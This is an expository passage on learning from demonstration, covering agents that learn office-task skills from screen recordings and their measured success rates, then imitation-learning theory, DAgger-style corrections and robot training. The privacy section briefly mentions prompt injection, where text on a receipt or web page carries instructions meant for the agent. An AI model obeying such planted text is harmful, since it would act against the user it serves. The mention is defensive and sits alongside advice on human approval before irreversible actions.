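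Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, describe a way to catch such errors. The software runs all the remaining programs on every row and highlights rows where their outputs differ. It would highlight the hotel row, and once the employee entered 126.00, it would discard both wrong programs. This can't help with a file name that isn't in the spreadsheet yet, or when every program the language can express is wrong. The user can also read the program or a description of it in ordinary language. Even so, Mayer, Soares and colleagues identify users' lack of confidence in the resulting programs as a key obstacle to adoption.

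### A model that reads a skill

An agent with a skill looks at the current screen, chooses an action and looks again, so it can close a pop-up, find a button that has moved and enter October's amounts. It can also judge whether a taxi ride was business travel, which FlashFill's text operations can't do. But it makes that judgement again each time, so it may categorize similar rides differently in October and November, even with the same skill.

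Nobody can check such a rule the way a synthesiser checks a formula against examples. *ValiAssist* (2026), which concerns feedback on students' programs, describes the same difficulty with rules whose conditions a language model judges at run time. It addresses this by having the instructor inspect the cases where a rule applies.

| Mechanism | What the user can inspect | What is assured |
|---|---|---|
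| Macro | Every click and keystroke | The same inputs in the same order |
| Synthesised program | The program and its output for each row | The right output for every example given |
| Model with a skill | The written instructions and the agent's actions | No particular outcome, even on the demonstrated task |

The research system in *Work2Skill* (2026) automatically checks that a skill file has the required structure and that the model reread the file after writing it, but it doesn't check that the instructions are correct.

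### Measured success rates

There appears to be no public evaluation of either commercial feature. The companies' documentation gives no success rates, and *Work2Skill* mentions both products without testing them. The best available evidence comes from research systems that work similarly.

For *Work2Skill*, people recorded 350 successful demonstrations, one per task. Sixty-four covered office and everyday tasks and took about two minutes each. The other 286 covered tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer tasks. The recorder captured video, input events and, where available, the names of on-screen buttons. A model wrote a skill from each recording, then attempted the task with and without that skill. The researchers also changed details of the 64 office and everyday tasks, such as a flight's destination and date, and reused the original skills.

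| Model | Office tasks | Office tasks, details changed | OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% → 48.4% | 37.5% → 46.9% | 71.0% → 78.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 42.2% → 50.0% | 45.3% → 54.7% | 78.0% → 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% → 20.3% | 12.5% → 21.9% | 32.2% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% → 12.5% | 6.3% → 12.5% | 26.9% → 32.5% |

*Share of tasks completed in full, without a skill and then with one.*

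Skills helped every model on every set of tasks, and they worked about as well when the details changed. But even the best models failed at least half of the office tasks after a person had shown them exactly what to do. Many of these failures were near misses. With skills, GPT-5.5 averaged 85 points out of 100 on the office tasks, although it fully completed fewer than half. An expense report with the right amounts and one missing receipt might also score well, but it would still be rejected. Stronger models have come out since, so current success rates may be higher.

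In *ShowUI-Aloha*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a demonstration carries over to a related task. For each of 361 desktop tasks, a tester demonstrated a variant with different files or other details, and the agent then had one attempt at the original. It completed 217, or 60.1%. On 30 of the tasks, it completed 19 with demonstrations and 11 without. Its success rate ranged from 91.3% in Chrome to 37.6% on tasks that involved several programs. The agent often chose the wrong icon or selected too much or too little text when dragging.

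A demonstration can also help an agent complete a task that other agents have failed. Li and colleagues at Microsoft randomly selected 20 tasks from 130 that three leading agents had all failed. Given one demonstration of each task, their agent completed 12. It checked the screen after every action and tried to undo mistakes; without those two abilities, it completed eight. The other agents' score of zero exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose only tasks that those agents had failed.

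Demonstrations seem to help most when the request is vague. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave an agent 85 tasks in Google Slides. On the 43 vaguely worded tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the agent succeeded 76.7% of the time without a demonstration and 86.0% with a plain list of the demonstrated actions. Grouping the same actions under headings such as "Open text box tool" raised the success rate to 90.7%. On the 42 precisely worded tasks, demonstrations made no significant difference. The agent sent commands directly to Google Slides, so it avoided the clicking errors that Zhang and colleagues' system made.

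In specialist work, people may have to add a lot to the recording. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on five tasks in software for designing solar power plants. Without demonstrations, the models completed one, two and three tasks. With demonstrations and user-written rules, all three completed all five. Users could write rules from their own knowledge or after watching the agent fail, so the recordings don't account for all of the improvement. The researchers also counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, a test that an agent with a 50% success rate would pass seven times out of eight.

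Only a small study compared demonstrations with other ways for ordinary users to instruct an agent. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people aged 20 to 24 to automate web tasks such as planning a trip. Participants were satisfied with the first result in 9 of 12 tasks when they demonstrated, 7 of 12 when they wrote a prompt and 10 of 12 when they built the workflow by hand. These differences are too small to rank the methods. But on the two harder tasks, participants found demonstrating significantly easier than prompting.

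The system showed its interpretation as a diagram that grew during the demonstration, but only two people noticed it changing. Participants mostly corrected mistakes afterwards, such as the agent using the wrong departure details for a trip. This suggests that a review screen is more useful after the recording than during it.

### Privacy and irreversible actions

A recording of an expense claim can include bank details, a home address and a colleague's message within a minute. Anthropic warns that its feature captures everything on the screen and anything the user says. It doesn't retain the video or audio, but it saves screenshots with the task until the user deletes the task. OpenAI tells users to avoid secrets and sensitive data, but doesn't specify in its Record & Replay documentation how long it keeps recordings. Private details could also end up in the skill itself, and a user who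 shared it with colleagues would share those details too.

Material on the screen can also be malicious. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which documents a feature that builds memories from screen captures, warns of prompt injection, where text on a web page contains instructions meant for the agent. Receipts come from outside the company that processes them, so one could contain such text.

An agent can easily reverse some errors with steps such as going back a page or closing a window. Two of the 20 tasks at Microsoft required it to restore an earlier state this way after a wrong action. These steps can't recall a submitted claim or a sent email. Xiao and colleagues' system compares the screen with the recording after each step and lets the user continue, retry or stop if they differ, but when the step is clicking Submit, the check comes after the click.

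The practical advice is therefore to have the agent stop before the last click. *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*, from Tom's Guide, suggests a prompt for expenses that has the agent ask the user to check the amount, category and receipt. The reviewer also keeps the first few replays small when the agent is moving files, because a misplaced file is harder to correct than a wrong entry in a form. The model could still fail to follow an instruction to ask for approval. An employer could enforce approval outside the model by giving the agent an account that can save draft claims but can't submit them.

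## Why small copying errors can grow

Suppose an agent filing expenses opens the wrong folder. The next screen never appeared in the recording, so the agent has to choose its next click without an example.

Supervised learning normally assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because a policy's actions influence the situations it meets later. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and they call the resulting growth of errors compounding error. A low loss on held-out demonstrations shows only that the policy copies well in situations the demonstrator encountered.

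### The quadratic bound

Let *ε* be the policy's error rate on the demonstrator's situations, averaged over the steps of the task. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, Ross and Bagnell's bound is

*J*(*π*_E) − *J*(*π*) ≤ *εT*²

The proof takes three steps:

1. Until its first wrong action, the policy visits the same situations as the demonstrator. The chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most *ε*ₜ, its error rate at that step of the demonstrations.
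2. The demonstrations give no information about what happens after a mistake. At worst, the policy earns nothing from then on while the demonstrator would have earned 1 at every step, so it loses at most *T*.
3. The chance of any mistake is at most *ε*₁ + … + *ε*_T = *εT*. Multiplying this by the largest possible loss gives *εT*².

A policy that errs 1% of the time, independently at each of 100 steps, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finishing without an error. The bound on its expected loss is 0.01 × 100² = 100 points, the maximum reward, so the theorem does not rule out a policy that earns nothing. On average, this policy would lose about 37 points if the first error always ruined the rest of the rollout, and one point if each error lost only the reward for the step on which it happened.

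No tighter bound holds in general if only *ε* and *T* are known, although this one looks loose. A policy that always gets the first action wrong and the other 99 right also has an error rate of 1%. If that first action knocks the mug off the table, the policy loses all 100 points. To guarantee a loss of at most 5% of the reward, the error rate has to be below one in 2,000 for 100 steps, and one in 10,000 for the roughly 500 control steps in Cowling's ball task.

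Errors can also multiply without any physical accident. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the previous one. By his formula, a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous answer makes about 29 mistakes over 100 predictions when it relies on its own answers.

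Ross and colleagues show that if the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action while losing at most *u* points, the total loss is at most *uεT*. With *u* = 3, the policy above would lose no more than three points. But *ε* must then be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations don't measure. Their algorithm DAgger, covered in the next section, collects the actions the demonstrator would take in those situations.

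### Whole rollouts instead of single actions

When actions are discrete, such as clicks on named buttons, a policy can do much better than the quadratic bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the policy's loss using the probability *q* that the policy and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a rollout. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. If the total reward lies between 0 and *R*, the policy therefore earns at most *R* · *q* less than the demonstrator on average.

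Log-loss suits this way of counting. Added up over a rollout, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole recorded sequence of actions, so minimising it fits complete rollouts. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*J*(*π*_E) − *J*(*π*) ≤ 8*R* · log(2|Π| / *δ*) / *n*

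where *n* is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The horizon has disappeared.

Suppose the robot earns one point for putting a mug in the box, training chooses among a million policies, and *δ* is 5%. The bound is then about 140/*n*, so 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 decisions or 10,000. But a small neural network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. If each setting counts as a policy, the same guarantee would take nearly 900 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also treat infinite sets of policies, using finer measures of complexity, but the formula is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for deciding how many demonstrations to record.

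The result has several conditions:

- **Total reward.** If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon.
- **Shared weights.** The same network has to choose the action at every step, as it does in most practical systems. With a separate policy for each step, |Π| grows with the horizon, and the quadratic bound can return.
- **A policy that training can find.** Π must contain the demonstrator's policy. It doesn't if she adjusts her speed to the weight of a cup and the robot can't sense weight.
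- **A consistent demonstrator.** If she sometimes passes a carton on the left and sometimes on the right, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. When every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with *T*² in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of policies, letting the learner question the demonstrator during training can't improve the bound. In their experiments, the demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated walker and play the Atari game Beam Rider. The imitators' shortfall relative to the total reward did not grow with the horizon, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly.

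### Actions that never match exactly

An operator may command an elbow angle of 30 degrees while the policy predicts 30.01. The policy has copied the operator very closely, but the two actions still differ. If this happens in every rollout, *q* is 1 and the bound above is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can reduce its average error in proportion to 1/*n* and still never match the demonstrator exactly. For continuous actions, a useful theory has to measure how far apart the actions are and how that difference affects what happens later.

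One would expect small distances to be harmless in a system where disturbances die out. To make this precise, compare two rollouts with states *s*ₜ and *s*′ₜ and actions *a*ₜ and *a*′ₜ. The system is stable if there are constants *C* ≥ 1 and *λ* between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of starting states and action sequences,

‖*s*ₜ − *s*′ₜ‖ ≤ *C* · *λ*ᵗ⁻¹ · ‖*s*₁ − *s*′₁‖ + *C* · Σ *λ*ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · ‖*a*ₖ − *a*′ₖ‖

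where the sum runs over all earlier steps *k*. With *C* = 1 and *λ* = 0.9, a one-centimetre difference at the start shrinks to about 3.5 millimetres after ten steps. If every action is off by one millimetre, the rollouts never end up more than ten millimetres apart.

A system is open-loop stable if this holds when it follows fixed lists of actions. It is closed-loop stable if this holds when a policy reacts to the state, where *a*ₜ is any disturbance added to the policy's action. A pole balanced on a fingertip is open-loop unstable, but a skilled person can make it closed-loop stable.

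Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small copying errors can grow exponentially even when a task is stable both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control. They construct a family of smooth tasks with both properties, in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrations to a small value *e*. For any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, the policy's error when running on at least one of these tasks is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ · *e*, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

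A policy is simple here if its average action varies smoothly with the state, any random noise in its actions is the same in every state, and it reacts only to the current state, with no clock or memory. An ordinary network trained with squared error to predict one action at a time usually fits this description. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, and even methods that know the reward, provided they learn only from the recordings.

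### Two systems with the same recordings

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that a learner cannot tell apart. Each has a sideways position *x* and a forward position *y*, and the policy can push on both. With one choice of the proof's parameter, the systems are:

System A: next *x* = 1.2*x* + 0.3*y* + *a*ₓ and next *y* = −0.3*x* + 0.6*y* + *a*ᵧ

System B: next *x* = −0.95*x* + 0.3*y* + *a*ₓ and next *y* = 0.6*y* + *a*ᵧ

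Without pushes, both systems settle at zero. In System A, *x* would grow by 20% a step on its own, but a positive *x* lowers *y*, and the lower *y* pulls *x* back.

The demonstrator starts with *x* = 0 and keeps it there. Since *y* would push *x* away from zero, she cancels the push with *a*ₓ = −0.3*y*. Meanwhile, *y* shrinks by 40% a step. She does the same in systems A and B, so the recordings are identical.

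A learner that copies her also cancels the influence of *y* on *x*. In System A, that influence kept *x* under control. The policy now needs its own response to a sideways error. For a smooth policy near zero, this response has the form *a*ₓ = *kx*. Each step multiplies the error by 1.2 + *k* in System A and by *k* − 0.95 in System B. The error shrinks in A only if *k* is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if *k* is between −0.05 and 1.95.

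No single value of *k* works for both systems. The best compromise, *k* = −0.125, makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so one millimetre becomes about 37 millimetres after 50 steps and 1.4 metres after 100. The demonstrator knows which system she is in and would use −1.2 in A or 0.95 in B, but she never has a sideways error to correct.

The initial error comes from another part of the task, where the demonstrator has to cancel a complicated curve that the learner can't determine exactly from any finite number of recordings. She lands on *x* = 0, and the learner lands slightly to one side. More demonstrations make this first miss smaller but provide no information about *k*. If ten times as many demonstrations cut the miss to a tenth, and errors grow by 5% a step, the error takes only about 47 more steps to reach the same size.

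Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a task built this way. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell while the policies' error when they performed the task rose, so the version with the lowest loss would have been a poor choice. Random actions did better than every learned policy in the comparison, because the system is stable without skilled control.

### Ways out of the argument

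This construction is only guaranteed to work against policies that have all three "simple" properties. In an easier pair of systems with only a sideways position *x*, the next *x* is either 1.1*x* + *a* or −1.1*x* + *a*. A policy with a clock can alternate between *a* = −1.1*x* and *a* = 1.1*x*. One of these actions brings the error to zero in each system, so the error lasts at most two steps and grows to at most 2.2 times its original size. A policy with memory can work out which system it is in from how *x* changes after its first action.

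Randomness can also help. If the policy picks one of the two responses at random with equal probability, it has a 50% chance of removing the error at each step. In the rare rollouts where it repeatedly picks the wrong response, however, the error more than doubles each time. A non-smooth policy can switch between the responses at different distances from zero.

Tossing coins this way isn't a practical way to control a robot, but the standard methods share features with these tricks. With action chunking, the next action depends on how much time has passed since the policy's last observation. With a diffusion policy, the randomness can vary with the state. On Simchowitz and colleagues' difficult task, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, even though the demonstrator had only one way of doing the task. Adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further and avoided exponential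 growth in error. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

A learner that knows how the system responds to actions can also prevent copying errors from compounding by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Ordinary cloning is enough if the demonstrations cover a sufficiently broad, smooth spread of states around the usual path, and the bound on its error then grows only in proportion to *T*.

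If the system may be open-loop unstable, changing the policy no longer helps in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from such demonstrations, including those with memory, randomness or abrupt responses, there is a task where the error grows at least as fast as 2ᵀ until it reaches a ceiling. An initial error of one thousandth could reach full size in about ten steps. The demonstrator keeps the system steady throughout, so her recordings don't show the instability. The proof requires a fairly complicated system, with at least 43 state variables for a horizon of 100. The error can still be controlled in some small unstable systems, including the easier pair above.

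### Chunks for stable systems

Two of the three researchers behind the negative results also worked on *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), which proves that action chunking prevents exponential growth if the system is open-loop stable, as defined above. The paper measures the squared distance from the demonstrator's states and actions at each step, caps it at 1, and adds it up over the rollout. With long enough chunks, this total is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on *T*.

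Chunking works because the policy can't amplify an error between observations. Suppose the system alone shrinks an error by 10% at each step, but each observation may lead the policy to triple it. A policy that observes at every step can multiply the error by 2.7 each time. With chunks of 11 steps, the error is multiplied by at most 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94, per chunk, so it dies out. Even if each observation made the error 30 times larger, chunks of 33 steps would be enough. This example is simplified, but in the proof, too, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

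To benefit from chunking, the robot has to carry out the chunk of actions, not just predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that hangs up a tool, using 100 rollouts from a trained program as demonstrations. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the prediction mattered much less. The policies received the full state, so chunking wasn't just making up for poor observations. But chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable.

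The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the system it implicitly models, which need not resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to ensure this stability during training.

Many robot arms come close to open-loop stability because the policy only supplies target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each target and corrects small disturbances on the way. But the controller doesn't correct disturbances to the objects around the arm. If the gripper knocks a mug two centimetres to the left, the mug stays there, although open-loop stability requires the difference to shrink. The theorem therefore applies better to an arm moving through free space than to the whole task.

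### Noise during the demonstration

For systems that may be unstable, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. Software adds a small random push to each of the demonstrator's actions before the robot carries it out, and she responds to the result. The recording contains her intended action, without the push. In the pair of systems above, a few pushes would move *x* away from zero, and her responses would reveal whether *k* should be −1.2 or 0.95, which is information missing from any number of perfect recordings.

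The proof assumes that the demonstrator keeps the system closed-loop stable, that the dynamics and policies are smooth, and that the noise stays below a limit that depends on this smoothness. Half the demonstrations contain noise and half don't. The total deviation is then at most a constant times

(*T* / *σ*²) × (the policy's squared error on the mixed demonstrations)

where *σ* is the strength of the noise. The bound grows in proportion to *T* instead of exponentially. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for unstable systems, which applies only to recordings of the demonstrator's undisturbed behaviour.

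The pushes can be random and don't have to be aimed at the robot's weak points. They enter the system through the robot's actions, just as a policy's errors do, so they move the system furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest.

On HalfCheetah, policies improved when they learned the intended actions, even with pushes of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies that learned the noisy actions failed badly. The method collected all its data in one round and performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Some demonstrations without pushes are still necessary because the pushes also shift the average path away from the normal one.

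The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that responded immediately to every push. A person reacts more slowly and may change how she demonstrates if the robot keeps jerking. With teleoperation, software can add the noise between her controller and the robot and record the command she gave. In kinesthetic teaching, her hand moves the arm directly, so software cannot add noise this way. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots, and it would be unsafe when the mug is full of hot coffee.

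### Rounding actions to fixed values

Some vision-language-action models turn continuous actions into discrete ones so that they can predict actions the way language models predict words. If the software divides a 50 cm range into 256 equal bins and replaces each position with the middle of its bin, the position changes by at most about one millimetre. The policy can then learn with log-loss, but the robot's actions differ slightly from the demonstrator's.

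Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that these differences need not grow exponentially. If the demonstrator's actions vary randomly, then, leaving out constants, the loss is at most

*T* · √(log(|Π| / *δ*) / *n*) + *T*² · *ε*_q

where *ε*_q is the rounding error. More demonstrations shrink the left-hand term but leave the other alone, which only finer rounding can reduce.

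The proof requires stability and a strict form of smoothness, in which the policy is very likely to choose the same action in two nearly identical states. Simchowitz and colleagues' policies are smooth in a weaker sense, since their actions change between such states, but only slightly. A policy with some random spread can meet the stricter condition. A deterministic policy generally can't, but rounding its actions into evenly sized bins allows a relaxed version of the condition, because nearby actions remain close after rounding.

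Some systems round actions to a representative set learned from the data instead of to even bins. Cao and Xie show that this can be dangerous by constructing a stable task where the learned rounding is very accurate on the demonstrations, but a policy that uses it loses a fixed share of the reward per step when it runs, even with unlimited data. The rounding sends some nearly identical actions to very different values, so a slight departure from the usual path can trigger the wrong action.

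They also offer a way to reduce *T*² · *ε*_q to *T* · *ε*_q without the smoothness condition. The learner trains a second model to predict how the state will change, runs the policy inside that model, and has the robot carry out the resulting actions without observing the actual state. The demonstrator's system must still be stable, and the learned model must be accurate enough to predict a whole rollout. Cao and Xie suggest using this method over shorter stretches, much like action chunks.

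### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The proofs of exponential error growth show that it happens in some tasks, but not that such tasks are common. Foster and colleagues' walker had continuous actions, and its imitators did not get worse over longer horizons. With enough demonstrations, Cowling's ACT policy usually succeeded over hundreds of control steps. Growth of 5% a step would have multiplied an early error by about 40 billion over 500 steps, so errors can't have grown at anything like that rate, perhaps partly because ACT uses long chunks. But some driving networks predicted people's actions better and still crashed more often, so the problem also occurs outside mathematical constructions.

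A user can test some of the assumptions that separate the good cases from the bad ones:

| Assumption | Where it matters | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances to the arm die out | Action chunking | Replay the same commands from two slightly different poses, with nothing in reach, and see whether the paths converge |
| The demonstrator can recover | Noise injection | Add small pushes during teleoperation and watch whether she returns to the task |
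| Actions are discrete | Foster and colleagues' bound | Look at what the policy outputs: a choice of button is discrete, a joint angle isn't |
| The demonstrator is consistent | The faster version of that bound | Repeat the same layout and look for different choices |
| Training can find the demonstrator's policy | Foster and colleagues; Cao and Xie | No direct test, but check that the robot's sensors register what she relied on |
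| Dynamics are smooth | Noise injection | No direct test, but expect trouble where the gripper hits something and the force jumps |

These checks can show that an assumption is false more easily than they can confirm it. Stability has to hold for every pair of starting states and every sequence of actions, and a user can try only a few. Even if all the assumptions hold, the bounds for continuous actions contain constants, such as *C* and *λ*, that hardly anyone knows for a particular robot and task. Without them, a user can't tell whether "a constant times the error" means the mug will land within one centimetre of the right place or within ten.

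## Corrections and practice after the first demonstrations

Someone who has recorded 50 demonstrations with a mug can't predict which unfamiliar situations the robot will end up in. She can run the policy to find out, then teach the robot what to do in them. The robot can also practise by itself and learn from its successes and failures.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the best-known algorithm for teaching a policy while it runs. Ross and colleagues describe these steps:

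1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the software trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and the software stores the situations it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each situation with the action she would have taken there.
4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the software keeps the policy that does best in validation.

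If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left of the mug, the demonstrator labels that situation "move right", which gives the next policy an example of how to get back. In some versions, the demonstrator's actions randomly replace the policy's actions part of the time in early rounds, because a poor policy gets into situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the policy has full control after the initial demonstrations, often worked best.

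Their bound again uses *u*, the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over. The error rate is now *ε*_N, that of the best single policy that training could have chosen, averaged over the situations reached in all *N* rounds. With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

*J*(*π*_E) − *J*(*π*) ≤ *u* · *T* · *ε*_N + a constant

where the constant doesn't grow with *T*. To prove this, imagine that the policy controls the first few steps of a rollout and the demonstrator finishes it. Giving the policy one more step costs at most *u*, and only if the two would have acted differently. Handing over all *T* steps this way costs at most *u* times the expected number of disagreements. The rest of the proof shows that repeated retraining produces a policy whose error rate in its own situations is close to *ε*_N.

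For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, leaving out the constant, the bound is:

| Worst result of one wrong action | *u* | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper loses one step | 1 | 1 point |
| The gripper needs three steps to get back to the mug | 3 | 3 points |
| The mug breaks at the start | 100 | 100 points |

The *εT*² bound for behaviour cloning is 100 points in every row, so DAgger improves the guarantee only when the demonstrator can recover from a mistake without losing many points. A corrective label cannot undo a mistake such as breaking a mug.

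The 1% error rate is also harder to reach than with cloning, because the policy now has to be right in awkward situations as well as ordinary ones. If the best available policy is wrong 5% of the time, the middle row becomes 15 points.

The theorem also needs far more rounds than people run in practice. Even with unlimited rollouts in each round, the number it needs grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. With limited rollouts, the general version needs on the order of *u*²*T*² rounds, which is 90,000 for the middle row, ignoring constant factors. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this number. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss generally has many low points.

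### Labelling without control

Labeling actions for DAgger is odd because the demonstrator pushes a joystick as if she were controlling the arm, while the arm follows the policy. At ten actions a second, a 20-second attempt at the mug task needs 200 labels.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why a person's labels are likely to be poor while the policy is in control. People steer by watching the effects of their actions, and in this case their actions have none. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, her actions have some effect, but the machine seems to respond late. She may then overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft lags. A theorem that assumes her labels are correct doesn't account for these errors.

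The robot also has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them. A crash does no damage in a racing game, one of the tests that Ross and colleagues used, but a poorly trained policy in a kitchen may knock over several mugs while she watches. It also reaches many situations that a competent policy would never need to handle, so she spends effort labelling them for little benefit.

### Taking over when necessary

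In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, the policy runs until the person decides to take over. She brings the robot back to a safe situation and then returns control. The software records her actions only while she is in control, so she sees the effect of each action it records.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. They trained a policy on 10,000 actions from a driver, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning, as measured by crashes and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. The researchers suspect that perceived lag had degraded the driver's labels, but they did not test that explanation separately.

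This method lacks some of DAgger's theoretical support because the person labels only the situations in which she has taken over. Kelly and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly enough.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, pointed out that HG-DAgger ignores useful information. If a driver lets the car continue, its position and steering are probably good enough. If she takes over, something was wrong just beforehand. Their algorithm learns a score for each action *a* in each situation *s*, with a threshold *B* for "good enough". In simplified form, it looks for scores that satisfy

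- score(*s*, *a*) ≥ *B* while she lets the policy continue
- score(*s*, *a*) < *B* just before she takes over
- score(*s*, her action) ≥ score(*s*, any other action) while she is in control

The policy can then learn that the middle of the track is better than the edge, even if she never demonstrates driving in the middle. In tests on a real and a simulated car, the policy learned to avoid collisions from scratch using a few hundred samples, or about one minute, of human driving. However, if she looks at her phone while the robot carries a cup over a laptop, the method treats her inattention as approval of the route.

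An algorithm can also decide when to hand over control. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) proposed SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the driving policy is about to make a large error. In their car-racing simulator, a steering error counted as large if it exceeded 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a squared error above 0.0025). When the network predicted an error of that size, a reference driver took over, and only those situations went into the new training data.

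When the second network monitored a policy trained only on demonstrations, the policy completed every traffic-free test lap, with the reference driver steering 7% of the time. In traffic, the reference driver steered 11% of the time. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly on the three test tracks without the reference driver's help.

The reference driver was a program with access to the exact positions of nearby cars. It could take over at any moment, whereas a person who has been reading may need several seconds. Zhang and Cho obtained similar results when the network predicted errors one second ahead, but that is still very little warning. The policy counted as "safe" if it would steer much as the reference driver would, even if its braking differed. SafeDAgger has no proved limit on how often it misses a dangerous situation, although some later methods for querying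 a demonstrator have one.

### How people correct robots now

Human-gated correction has become a common step in training large robot models. *DeMaVLA* (2026), for example, trains a clothes-folding policy on demonstrations, then has an operator step in when a fold goes wrong, which avoids continuous labelling. The operator may also have an easier job than during the original demonstrations, because the policy already makes roughly the right movement, as *Pixel-UMI* (2026) notes.

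Recent systems make the handover from robot to operator less abrupt. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which concerns robot hands with many joints, the operator can rewind the robot to any point in the last five seconds. A display helps her match her pose to the robot's, and the software then blends from the robot's hand position to hers over two seconds. Without this, the robot's fingers could jump when she takes over. Rewinding moves only the robot back, so a mug that has fallen stays on the floor.

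Researchers differ on how much recovery to teach. *RaC* (2025) has people return the robot to a familiar position and then demonstrate the correct movement. On three two-armed tasks, including hanging up a shirt, this worked better than collecting more full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) shows the operator the upcoming movement so that she can intervene before anything goes wrong. Policies trained this way made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on later corrections. Both results make sense if a policy needs to know how to recover but can also learn to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong.

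People's corrections are less reliable than the theory assumes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised about 2,000 simulated attempts at three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, judged against reference behaviour that had mastered each task.

Novices may find corrections harder still. In Ajanović and colleagues' supermarket study, 14 of the 16 participants had no experience with learning from demonstration. Participants could correct the arm by grasping it while it moved, and a short nudge would often have been enough. But they had trouble judging when to start and stop. Many kept guiding the arm until the end of the task, so the correction became another full demonstration and took as much effort.

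*BEE* (2026) allows for inconsistent corrections. It learns how people usually correct the robot and how much their corrections vary along each dimension of the movement. If people always lower the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways by different amounts, the policy has to stay close to their height but can find its own sideways position by trial and error. On real tasks, the method scored 91.2% on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

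### Practising for a reward

A robot can learn from corrections how to avoid a mistake, but rarely how to work faster than its teacher. Reinforcement learning can make it faster because it adjusts the policy to earn more reward instead of matching recorded actions. Learning from scratch on a real robot would take a huge number of bad attempts, so researchers usually start with a policy trained by imitation.

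Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robots this way in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** A diffusion policy learns from teleoperated demonstrations.
2. **Practice in batches.** The software improves the policy using stored data, the robot tries the new policy, and its attempts join the data for the next batch. The policy also goes through imitation training again on the enlarged collection.
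3. **Practice with immediate updates.** The software keeps improving the policy using fresh attempts, to remove the rare failures that remain.

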